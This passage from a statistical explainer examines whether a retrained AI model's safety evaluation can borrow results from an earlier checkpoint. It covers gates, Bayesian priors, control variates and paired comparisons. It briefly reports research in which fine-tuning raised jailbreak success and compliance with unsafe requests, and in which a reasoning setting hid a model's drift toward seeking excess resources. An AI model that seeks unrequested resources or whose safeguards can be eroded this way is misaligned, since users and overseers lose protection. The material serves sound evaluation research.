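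Using a gate that becomes more accurate with more data does not restore the error guarantee. *Model Selection and Inference* (2005), an earlier paper by the same two statisticians, calls it a myth that a selection method has no effect on later inference if it finds the right model in large samples. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) describes an extreme case in which, as the sample grows, the usual confidence intervals after some such methods reach their stated coverage at every fixed parameter value, but their worst-case coverage goes to zero.

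In the proof by Yang and colleagues, the critical drifts are those near the margin. If the drift is fixed below the margin, the gate eventually passes almost every time, and if it is fixed above, the gate eventually always fails. Either way, the verdict stops depending on chance, so the faulty step does no harm in the limit unless the drift exactly equals the margin. A trial in which the gate passes 31% of the time is far from that limit.

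Valid tests are still possible. *Uniform Asymptotic Inference and the Bootstrap After Model Selection* (2015) avoids Leeb and Pötscher's result by using a different statistic, whose behaviour is known conditional on the selection, instead of estimating the problematic distribution. Rerunning the gate inside each shuffle also avoids the result, because it needs only random assignment and doesn't estimate the drift.

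### Why a threshold claim has nothing to shuffle

Shuffling works for a baseline comparison because its two current groups are interchangeable if the treatment does nothing. A threshold claim compares one group with a fixed number, so there is no second group of current results to shuffle with. The only labels available are "old" and "new", and shuffling those tests whether the two checkpoints have the same rate, which can be true even when both are over the limit.

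The developer could run the old checkpoint on the 400 new prompts to create a second group for a fresh comparison. Shuffling could then show whether retraining had changed the failure rate, but it would not show that either checkpoint's rate was below 5%.

Simulation can replace shuffling. The developer simulates many sets of 400 new results with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, applies the gate and the final test to each set together with the real old results, and tightens the rule until at most 5% of the sets pass. This still caps false clearance at 5%, whatever the old checkpoint's true failure rate was. But this is the same as the worst-drift calibration, and with 60 old failures it gives the same pass mark as the new results alone.

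## Can old results help without a gate?

The developer with 60 old failures illustrates a general result. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues proved that whenever a uniformly most powerful test exists, independent outside data cannot increase power unless the analyst accepts a higher Type I error rate. The proof covers gates, Bayesian weighting and any other way of combining the two datasets.

A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same cap on Type I errors has higher power against any alternative. For failure counts, that test is a cut-off. Each extra failure in the new sample multiplies the odds that the model fails 3% of the time, rather than at the 5% limit, by about 0.59, so low counts are the best evidence for the 3% rate. A test therefore has the most power when it rejects the 5% rate only for the lowest counts, using as much of the Type I error cap as it can. Low counts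 are also the best evidence for a rate of 2% or 4%, so the same cut-off is best against all three.

The rest of the proof relies on the old results being fixed before the developer grades the new answers. Any rule that uses the old results then amounts to a list of new failure counts that lead to clearance. That list is a test on the new results alone, so it can't do better than the best such test with the same error rate.

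### Every gate is another cut-off

The table shows what the earlier rules amount to when the old sample has exactly 60 failures. The probabilities are exact binomial ones.

| Rule | New failures allowed in 400 | False clearance, new checkpoint at 5% | Chance of clearing an unchanged model at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New results only | 12 | 3.6% | 58% |
| Equivalence gate, 2-point margin | 13 | 6% | 68% |
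| Equivalence gate, 3-point margin | 16 | 21% | 90% |
| Difference gate, 5% level | 21 | 65% | 99% |
| Always pool | 42 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A developer who likes the third row can get the same effect without the old results by announcing that 16 failures are acceptable. This also makes the 21% false clearance rate much easier to see.

Averaged over the chance variation in the old sample, the gates do slightly worse than a plain cut-off on the new results alone. By the normal approximation used earlier, the 2-point gate clears an unchanged model 69% of the time, with a false clearance rate of 8%. At the same false clearance rate, the plain cut-off clears it 71% of the time. The 3-point gate clears it 91% of the time with a false clearance rate of 25%, against 93% for the plain cut-off at that rate. The gates do worse because their cut-off varies with chance in the old sample, which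 is unrelated to the new checkpoint.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues show how the gain disappears in their trial of 40 children. The trial needs 13 responses without the adult data and 11 with the gate. Running the second-stage tests at 2% instead of 5% restores the error cap but raises the requirement back to 13. Three of the four Bayesian methods they tried needed 12 responses and the other needed 11, but a stricter threshold raised the requirement to 13 for each of them.

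Some methods perform worse than a test that ignores the old data. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues constructed a deliberately extreme method that uses the results of 100 adults only if the children's response rate exactly equals the adults' 30%. Tightening its threshold enough to control the error rate produces a trial that succeeds if 12 children respond, fails if 13, 14 or 15 do, and succeeds again if 16 or more do.

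The theorem extends to many baseline comparisons. For comparing two groups' pass rates, one test is the most powerful among "unbiased" tests, which are at least as likely to reject a false null hypothesis as a true one. Borrowing old results therefore either raises the error rate or makes the test biased.

There is an exception when the old and new data come from the same distribution and the analyst treats both as random. If retraining could not change the failure rate, a 5% rate for the new checkpoint would imply the same rate for the old one, and the pooled test on 2,400 prompts would be valid. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues note that this rarely happens in practice, because it amounts to treating both samples as one trial. For a retrained model, it would mean assuming that retraining left the failure rate unchanged, which is what the developer needs to check.

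### The case for giving up strict control

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues would rather give up strict error control than stop borrowing old data. They argue that a strict cap on the error rate protects against every possible true rate, but only one true rate generates the data. If the old data are close to that rate, borrowing makes a correct decision more likely, so the main question is whether to trust the old data. Viele argues in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* that the answer depends on what "type 1 error control" controls. If the aim is fewer false positive conclusions, he says, borrowing control data can be the better choice.

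For a single developer with 60 old failures, borrowing old results still only moves the cut-off, which lowers one error rate and raises the other. Both rates can fall together only on average over many retrainings, because borrowing makes the cut-off easier to meet after good old results and harder to meet after bad ones.

Suppose half of all old checkpoints fail 3% of the time and half fail 5%, and the old sample is large enough to tell which is which. Retraining leaves the rate unchanged nine times in ten and otherwise switches it to the other value. One developer ignores the old results and clears a new checkpoint if it has at most 12 failures in 400. Another uses the old results, allowing up to 16 failures if the old rate was 3% and up to 10 if it was 5%. The first developer clears 3.6% of the new checkpoints at the 5% limit and holds back 42% of those at 3%. The second clears 3.0% and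 holds back 15%, respectively.

But the second developer clears 21% of the models that deteriorated from 3% to 5%. These models make up a tenth of the new checkpoints at the limit but about 70% of the false clearances. The average false clearance rate is low because deterioration is rare, so it is not very reassuring for an evaluation meant to detect deterioration.

The argument is stronger for old control groups. Calderazzo and colleagues calculated average error rates, assuming that the true control mean varies exactly as the old data suggest. Full borrowing then has an average Type I error rate of 2.5%, the same as a test without old data, and higher power for every positive treatment effect. In a repeat of the novice trial, that assumption is about how similar the new recruits are to the old ones, which training a new model doesn't affect.

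Some trial planners openly accept a higher risk of false positives. *Bayesian methods*, a paper on sepsis trials, explains that the Tigris trial will use favourable results from an earlier trial, EUPHRATES, to gain power. The paper acknowledges that if the treatment does nothing, the analysis has more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit. A stricter threshold would fix that but cancel the gain in power, so the paper sees no point in borrowing if strict error control is the top priority.

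### Giving old results partial weight

Bayesian methods express an analyst's beliefs about the failure rate $p$ as a probability distribution. The distribution before the new results is called the prior, and the updated one is the posterior. The developer could clear the new checkpoint if the posterior gives at least a 95% probability that $p$ is below 5%.

A power prior counts each old result as a fraction $\delta$ of a new one:

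$$\pi(p \mid \text{old}) \propto L(p;\text{old})^{\delta}\,\pi_0(p).$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the old results at each value of $p$, and $\pi_0$ is a vague starting prior. The old results have no influence when $\delta = 0$ and count in full when $\delta = 1$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the developer's 2,000 old results count as 100 prompts with 3 failures.

A robust mixture prior combines a prior based on the old results with a vague one:

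$$\pi(p) = w\,\pi_{\text{old}}(p) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{vague}}(p).$$

The weight $w$ is the analyst's initial probability that the old results apply. The new data update this weight according to how well each component predicted them. With $w = 0.5$ and all 2,000 old results in the first component, 12 new failures raise the weight on the old results to 96%, while 25 failures lower it to about 22% and 30 lower it to about 1%.

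The next table applies the 95% posterior rule to the running example, again with 60 old failures. The vague prior is Jeffreys' prior, which Kopp-Schneider and colleagues also use.

| Prior | New failures allowed in 400 | False clearance, new checkpoint at 5% | Chance of clearing an unchanged model at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prior only | 13 | 6% | 68% |
| Power prior, $\delta = 0.05$ | 14 | 10% | 77% |
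| Mixture prior, $w = 0.1$ | 15 | 15% | 85% |
| Mixture prior, $w = 0.5$ | 18 | 38% | 96% |

The mixture prior handles a large deterioration well. It clears a new checkpoint only with 18 or fewer failures, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the true failure rate were 8%. Always pooling with these 60 old failures allows 42 new ones and would clear the same checkpoint about 97% of the time. The mixture prior is much less sensitive to moderate drift. Even if the new sample has 20 failures, which puts it exactly at the failure-rate limit, the weight on the old results is still 78%. An initial weight of 50% on the old results leads to more false clearances than the 3-point gate does.

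Calderazzo and colleagues also point out a weakness in a common version of the mixture prior, where the vague component is centred on the old mean and counts as a single observation. In two-arm trials with normally distributed outcomes, even that small influence drives the Type I error rate towards 100% as drift becomes extreme.

### A cap on the extra error

Calderazzo and colleagues propose choosing the acceptable error rate first and borrowing only as much old data as that rate allows. Their method starts from a fully Bayesian analysis of a trial that borrows old control data. For each possible mean of the current controls, they find the significance level at which an ordinary test, without the old data, would reach the same conclusion. For example, if the current controls do worse than the old ones, borrowing makes the treatment look less effective, which is equivalent to testing at a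 stricter level.

Call this equivalent level $\kappa_B$. The compromise keeps it between two bounds:

$$\kappa = \max\bigl(\min(\kappa_B,\ \alpha_{\text{up}}),\ \alpha_{\text{low}}\bigr).$$

In their example, the ordinary test has a level of 2.5%, with an upper bound of 7.5% to limit Type I errors and a lower bound of 1% to limit the loss of power. A variant also phases out the old data as the two control groups diverge, and discards them completely once the difference reaches four standard errors.

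The capped rule rejects the null hypothesis only when an ordinary test at the 7.5% level would also reject it, so its error rate can't exceed 7.5%, whatever the drift. For the same reason, its power can't exceed that of the ordinary 7.5% test. Calderazzo and colleagues suspect that adaptive borrowing methods in general never match a plain test with the same maximum error rate. For the capped rule, this follows from the formula.

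The capped rule loses power but makes fewer errors than the plain 7.5% test when the old controls are a good match. That advantage disappears in a threshold claim once the old results are known, because the cap then just sets the number of failures allowed. With a 10% cap, the developer could allow at most 14 failures in 400, and an unchanged model would pass 77% of the time. This is still clearer than a gate, because the developer has to state the 10% cap in advance and defend it.

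### The FDA's position

The FDA, the US drug regulator, has moved towards accepting borrowing without strict error control, provided that sponsors justify it. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier FDA draft on adaptive trials, which acknowledged that holding the Type I error rate at a conventional level generally reduces or eliminates the benefits of borrowing. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which the FDA issued as draft guidance in 2026, states that the 2.5% cap on one-sided error used in almost all ordinary trials "may not be applicable or appropriate" when a trial borrows information.

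The draft describes two alternatives. A sponsor can interpret the posterior probability directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% probability that the drug is ineffective. Or the sponsor can set the threshold by weighing benefits and risks, including the harm from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. Both depend on the prior, so the FDA expects sponsors to specify it in advance, justify the relevance of the old data, simulate what happens when old and new data conflict, and agree on the approach with the agency. It advises them to start that discussion early.

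The FDA warns that if a sponsor uses adult results at full weight in a trial with children, the adult data alone may already meet the success criterion, and the children's results may hardly matter. In the running example, the developer's 2,000 old results at full weight would likewise meet the 5% limit before anyone had graded a new answer. In many such cases, the FDA considers it more reasonable to use a prior centred on a similar benefit but with more uncertainty.

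The draft guidance does not make clear when a sponsor may abandon the conventional cap. The industry group BIO asked the FDA to explain when it expects calibration to the Type I error rate and when it considers this optional, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, according to an FDA event listing in CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian Draft Guidance*.

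Retrained models are more like medical devices than drugs, because manufacturers revise devices. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* reports that device trials borrow extensively from earlier trials, but warns that results can vary substantially from one generation of a device to the next.

### Asking both checkpoints the same questions

The no-gain theorem assumes that the old results are independent of the new ones. That assumption fails if both checkpoints answer the same prompts. The developer can then use the old results without treating them as evidence about the new checkpoint's failure rate.

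The developer could draw the 400 prompts for the new test at random from the 2,000 old ones instead of using fresh prompts. This requires a record of the old outcome for each prompt, and the prompts must have stayed out of the training data. The 400 may by chance be harder than average, which the developer can check using the old results. If the old checkpoint failed 3% of all 2,000 prompts but 4% of the 400, the 400 are probably harder than the full set, and the new checkpoint's observed failure rate is probably too high.

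Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. Let $\bar y_n$ be the new checkpoint's failure rate on the $n = 400$ prompts, $\bar x_n$ the old checkpoint's rate on the same 400, and $\bar x_N$ its rate on all $N = 2{,}000$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y_n - b\,(\bar x_n - \bar x_N),$$

where $b$ determines the size of the correction.

Because the 400 prompts are a random subset, $\bar x_n$ and $\bar x_N$ have the same average, namely the old checkpoint's true rate. Their difference averages zero, so for any fixed $b$,

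$$E[\hat p] = p_{new} - b\,(p_{old} - p_{old}) = p_{new}.$$

The old rate cancels out. Drift of any size therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, and the developer needs neither a gate nor a margin.

The gain in precision depends on how strongly the two checkpoints' outcomes are correlated across prompts. Write $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of a single old and a single new outcome, and $\rho$ for their correlation. Since the 400 prompts are part of the 2,000, both the variance of $\bar x_n - \bar x_N$ and its covariance with $\bar y_n$ contain the factor $1/n - 1/N$:

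$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n} + \left(\frac1n - \frac1N\right)\left(b^2\sigma_x^2 - 2b\rho\sigma_x\sigma_y\right).$$

The best choice is $b = \rho\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, the slope from a regression of new outcomes on old ones. Substituting it gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n}\left[1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac nN\right)\right].$$

With 400 of 2,000 prompts, the bracket is $1 - 0.8\rho^2$. The table shows the effect on the threshold claim for a new checkpoint at 3%. It uses the normal approximation and assumes that the developer knows the correlation and that the correlation is the same at the limit.

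| Correlation between old and new outcomes | Standard error compared with 400 new results alone | Equivalent number of new prompts | Chance of clearing the model at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 400 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 431 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 500 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 658 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 1,136 | 97% |

In every row, the false clearance rate for a model at the limit stays at about 5%. A correlation of 0.5 gives the developer about the same power as the 2-point gate, without the extra error.

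When both checkpoints fail 3% of the time, the correlation is roughly the share of the new checkpoint's failed prompts that the old one also failed. At a correlation of 0.7, the old checkpoint also failed about 8 or 9 of every 12 prompts that the new one failed.

The correction can work for or against the model. Suppose the correlation is 0.7, so $b$ is also 0.7 and the cut-off for the corrected rate is about 3.6%. If the new checkpoint fails 15 of the 400 prompts and the old one failed 16, the correction lowers the new rate from 3.75% to 3.05% and the model passes. If the new checkpoint fails only 12 but the old one failed 8, the subset was easy, so the correction raises the new rate from 3.0% to 3.7%. The model then fails, although it would have passed without the correction.

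Drift can still reduce the gain. If the old checkpoint fails 3% of the time and the new one 5%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.77, even if the new checkpoint fails every prompt that the old one failed. Less overlap lowers the correlation further, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Grading errors in the old results have the same effect, as long as the 400 prompts were graded the same way as the other 1,600.

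### How much correlation to expect

A developer can't assume a high correlation just because one checkpoint came from the other. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that identify the questions on which an update makes a model worse. It covered updates such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and found none that works in every case. The developer therefore has to measure the correlation from the 400 pairs of outcomes.

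If the correlation is close to zero, the best $b$ is too, and the developer gets the ordinary estimate. But a low failure rate leaves few failures for estimating the correlation. With 12 new failures, the standard error of the share that overlaps with the old ones is about 13 percentage points. A developer who overestimates the correlation will also overstate the precision of the result, which brings back some false clearances. Calculating the standard error with a correlation of 0.45 when the true value is 0.7 is safer, and still raises the chance of clearing the model from 60% to about 71%.

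Estimating $b$ from the same 400 pairs also introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Fixing $b$ in advance, perhaps at the slope from a previous pair of checkpoints, avoids this bias. A poor choice of $b$ makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluation researchers usually meet the same idea as prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. It combines a small set of trusted labels with a large set of cheap predictions. In its basic form, the estimate is the average prediction over the large set plus the average error of the predictions on the labelled set. With the old outcomes as predictions, this is

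$$\hat p = \bar x_N + (\bar y_n - \bar x_n),$$

which is the control-variate estimate with $b = 1$. Setting $b$ to 1 helps only if the old outcomes are good predictors. For two checkpoints with the same failure rate, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, the correction would increase the variance by 32%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the size of the correction from the data to avoid this.

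In model evaluation, the predictions usually come from an automated grader that scores the current model's answers, while experts grade a sample. Recent work that draws on the method includes *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026). Using an automated grader requires running the new checkpoint on all 2,000 prompts, while using the old outcomes requires running it on only 400, which matters when running the model is the main expense. A developer who has both automated grades and old outcomes can include both in the regression.

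*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses control variates to carry information from past evaluation rounds into new ones. The data came from a technology company that evaluates models for generating 3D objects. Trained experts had graded only some of the past outputs, and less reliable graders had labelled the rest. HERO first uses the old data to estimate how often each grader makes mistakes. It then adjusts the estimate for the new round according to how the current sample differs from the much larger historical one.

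In a test on detecting defects, adjusting with labels predicted by GPT-5 reduced the standard deviation of the estimated defect rate from 7.0 to 6.4 percentage points. A second test, on safety, used the words in the text as the covariate. Across both tests, Ruan and colleagues report that the adjustment reduced the standard deviation by about 5% to 10%, which is equivalent to adding 11% to 23% more graded examples. For the developer with 400 prompts, that would be roughly 45 to 95 extra prompts.

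These gains are modest, but HERO does not use an old model's outcomes on the same prompts, which could correlate more strongly with the new model's outcomes. HERO also compares the current prompts with a historical average from other prompts, so its adjustment introduces bias if the mix of prompts has changed. Ruan and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. The random subset does not require the assumption that the mix has stayed the same.

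A repeat of the novice trial can't use old outcomes in quite this way, because the new participants are different people. The developer could instead use the old controls to build a model that predicts success from characteristics such as laboratory experience, and then adjust for each new participant's predicted score. *Externally Controlled Trials* includes this approach, called prognostic adjustment, among the methods for using outside data robustly. Random assignment balances the scores between the two groups on average, so the comparison stays unbiased even if the model predicts badly and the old data don't help. But only 5 of the 76 old controls succeeded, so the developer would have very little data on what predicts success.

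## Are results from two checkpoints comparable enough to pool?

An old trial and a new one enrol different patients, and the usual formulas for pooling assume this. But evaluators tend to run every checkpoint on the same benchmark, so the old and new results share their prompts. This problem didn't affect the gates in the running example because the new checkpoint answered 400 fresh prompts. Suppose instead that the benchmark has only 400 prompts and the old checkpoint answered each five times. The developer still has 2,000 old results, but they contain much less information.

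### Prompt variance and answer variance

Besides the choice of prompts, a measured failure rate depends on how the model happens to answer, since it may fail a prompt on one try and pass it on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score along these lines. If $x_i$ is the chance that a checkpoint fails prompt $i$, and $p$ is its overall failure rate, then the variance of a single pass/fail result is

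$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(x_i) + E[x_i(1-x_i)].$$

Here $\text{Var}(x_i)$ is the prompt variance and $E[x_i(1-x_i)]$ is the answer variance. With $n$ prompts answered $K$ times each, the measured rate has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x_i)}{n} + \frac{E[x_i(1-x_i)]}{nK}}.$$

Extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the answer variance.

Suppose a checkpoint fails 60% of the time on 5% of prompts and never fails on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 3%. The prompt variance is 0.0171 and the answer variance is 0.0120. The table assumes retraining changed nothing, which is the best case for pooling.

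| Results on the same 400 prompts | Standard error by the usual formula | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (new only) | 0.85 points | 0.85 points |
| 800 (one old answer per prompt added) | 0.60 points | 0.76 points |
| 2,400 (five old answers per prompt added) | 0.35 points | 0.69 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.65 points |

The pooled sample of 2,400 gives about as much information as 610 fresh prompts. A developer who applies the usual formula therefore understates the standard error by half, and the final test makes too many errors even without drift. For example, if 8.3% of prompts cause failures 60% of the time, so that both checkpoints fail exactly 5% of the time, the pooled test clears the new checkpoint about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

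Miller's remedy is to average the answers to each prompt and calculate the standard error across those averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that prompt variance can be ignored only when no other questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. A limit on harmful answers normally concerns requests users haven't made yet, so prompt variance normally has to be counted.

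Overlap affects the formula's accuracy much less when the old results cover many more prompts than the new ones. If the old checkpoint answered 2,000 different prompts once and the new one answered 400 of those, the correct standard error of the pooled rate is 0.38 points, close to the formula's 0.35. The developer could then also use the old answers as a covariate, without a gate.

### A paired gate

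Shared prompts make the gate more accurate, provided that it compares the checkpoints prompt by prompt. Let $d_i$ be the new checkpoint's average result on prompt $i$ minus the old one's, and $D$ the mean of these differences. The gate's standard error should be

$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i - D)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

A prompt that is equally hard for both checkpoints adds nothing to the average difference. In the example with five old answers per prompt, the standard error of the difference is 0.60 points for an unchanged model, while the formula for independent samples gives 0.93. An equivalence gate with a 2-point margin would then pass the unchanged model about 91% of the time, up from 40% with fresh prompts.

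Treating paired samples as independent also weakens a difference gate. If the failure rate rises from 3% to 5% because more prompts start to cause failures, the paired gate misses the increase about 42% of the time, while the independent-samples gate misses it about 61% of the time.

Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, variance among a model's answers to the same question is usually the larger part of the total variance. Collecting repeated answers therefore makes the pooling test considerably more sensitive. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

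Related prompts need a further correction. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six different wordings, and found that the similarity between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, 180 prompts therefore carry only as much information as 60 independent ones. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences handles this by adding up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them:

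$$SE_{clustered} = \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - D)\Bigr)^2}.$$

The number of prompts that a paired equivalence gate needs depends on how often the checkpoints disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studies models that developers have compressed to run more cheaply and gives the formula

$$n = q\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{M}\right)^2,$$

where $q$ is the share of prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. Singh says that this gives 80% power when the true difference is zero, but it gives only about 60%. An equivalence test can fail on either side, and the formula allows a 20% chance of failure on each. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power and increases the number of prompts by 39%.

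In the running example, two identical checkpoints that each answer once would disagree on 2.4% of prompts. With a 2-point margin, the corrected formula requires about 510 prompts, compared with about 1,250 per checkpoint for independent samples of equal size. The compressed models in Singh's collection typically disagreed with the originals on 12% of items, and that rate of disagreement would raise the requirement to about 2,570 prompts.

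### When the measurement changes

A paired gate compares two sets of recorded results, which can differ even if the model hasn't changed. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23% to 57%. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, converted nine free-text items to a fixed-choice format, and every model's score on questions asked without the policy text rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

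Sampling settings matter too. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. In a true/false example by Miller, a model scores 67% on average at a temperature of 1 and 75% at a temperature of 0. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made fine-tuned Llama models fulfil more unsafe requests on average, but made no clear difference to Mistral models. The server may also matter, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, although some of this may be chance.

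To separate these effects from drift, the developer needs to know how the old checkpoint performs in the current set-up. Write $F(\text{old}, A)$ for the old checkpoint's failure rate in the original set-up and $F(\text{new}, B)$ for the new one's rate in the current set-up. Then

$$F(\text{new},B) - F(\text{old},A) = \bigl[F(\text{old},B) - F(\text{old},A)\bigr] + \bigl[F(\text{new},B) - F(\text{old},B)\bigr].$$

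The first bracket is the effect of the set-up, and the second is the model's drift. If a more lenient grader lowers the measured rate by 2 points and retraining raises it by 2 points, these effects cancel, so the recorded results match and will probably pass the gate.

| What changed | What the developer should redo |
|---|---|
| Grader, answer key or extraction rule | Regrade the stored old answers |
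| System prompt, tools or temperature | Run the old checkpoint in the new set-up |
| Server or software version | Run both checkpoints on the same system |
| Wording of the prompts | Run both checkpoints on the new wording |

Regrading takes little work with an automated grader, as long as the developer kept the answers. The other changes require running the old checkpoint again, which takes about as much compute per result as testing the new one. A developer who can rerun all 2,000 old prompts would do better to run them on the new checkpoint and skip pooling. A smaller rerun can reveal a large effect from the set-up but may miss one of a point or two.

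A single old run can also mislead. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) initially found two gaps between model versions, each based on one run of the older model. When the runs were repeated about a day later, only one gap remained.

### A grader with constant errors

Kaplan argues that a grader's mistakes cancel in a comparison if the grader treats both checkpoints alike. This is true of some mistakes. Suppose that a grader catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable answers. The measured difference is

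$$(s-f)(p_{new}-p_{old}).$$

A constant rate of false alarms no longer shifts the comparison, but missed failures still shrink the measured difference. Kaplan's grader for medical advice flagged 77% of a set of known harmful answers and none of the correct ones. With such a grader, a real drift of 2 points would appear as 1.5, and a 2-point margin would allow a real drift of up to 2.6 points. Missed failures are a worse problem for the final threshold test, because they lower the measured failure rate itself.

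The grader may also be less accurate on one checkpoint than on the other. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety prompts and that automated graders are unreliable on such answers. If the true failure rate rose from 3% to 5%, but the grader caught 77% of the old checkpoint's failures and only 46% of the new one's, the measured rate would stay at about 2.3%.

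### A setting that hides drift

In Kaplan's main experiment, the set-up stayed constant, which hid a large change. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether each version would seek more resources or access than its task required, and compared it with a version trained only on correct answers.

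When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model gave acceptable answers 1.2 percentage points less often than the comparison version. The 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 3 points of zero, so the two versions would have passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning and retested the same two versions, the difference was 30 points.

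The drift therefore depends on the set-up, so rerunning the old checkpoint in one set-up does not show how large the drift is in another. Developers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If users will get the model in both modes, the developer needs a separate gate for each.

### How much does retraining change behaviour?

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety results vary across fine-tuned checkpoints. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general-purpose datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved checkpoints during training. They then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests, and an automated grader recorded how many the checkpoint fulfilled.

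Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. Changing only the random seed could also make a large difference. In the most extreme case, one checkpoint fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. Randomness in the answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it gives a score on 440 prompts a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. Kaplan's repeated training runs agreed within their margins of error, so seeds don't always matter this much. But a developer who retrains a model with the same recipe still has to test the new checkpoint.

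The content of the training data clearly affected how much harmfulness rose. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers, harmfulness rose far less than when they trained it on human-written answers to the same questions. After one pass through one of the datasets, the model was slightly safer than before.

Safety training can also survive later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied four open models on 144 simulated tasks in which an agent uses tools. Most of the requests were legitimate, and the risk was that the agent would act carelessly, for example by guessing a patient's new drug dose. Plaut trained the models for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

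$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{safety after both} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety after helpfulness training only}}.$$

On average, 84% of the gain persisted, with a range of 64% to 105% across models and training settings. Values above 100% are probably due to chance. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training erased almost all of the gain from helpfulness training, so one type of training can be much more disruptive than another. Even 84% persistence isn't enough to justify pooling, because the lost 16% could easily exceed a narrow margin.

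Plaut used one benchmark and one training method, and did not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety gains. Studies of refusals in chat have often found larger effects. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data sharply increased the success of attacks, sometimes after only 100 examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) from single digits to as much as 87%.

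Retraining can change some behaviours and leave others the same. Kaplan's training on correct medical advice did not make Qwen seek more resources, but with reasoning off, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 points. A developer would therefore make a serious mistake by pooling refusal results because the model had passed a gate on resource-seeking. Vishnubhotla and colleagues add that conclusions about fine-tuning and safety can change with the choice of benchmark and grader.

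Commercial updates also tend to change scores by more than a narrow margin. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on three benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The average score changed by at least 2 points in seven of the nine comparisons. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models' scores had room to change, and none were safety tests. Changes in failure rates near a safety limit may therefore be smaller.

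### Equal averages, different failures

A model's average score can stay the same even if many of its answers change, as long as gains and losses balance. Researchers call a change from right to wrong, or the reverse, a "flip". *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term for compressed models, whose accuracy often changed by 2% or less while 5% or more of their answers flipped.

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the items went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

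Retrained models show the same pattern, although a single answer per prompt cannot distinguish a real change from chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while results on 21% of the questions changed "reliably". Using only one answer per question missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

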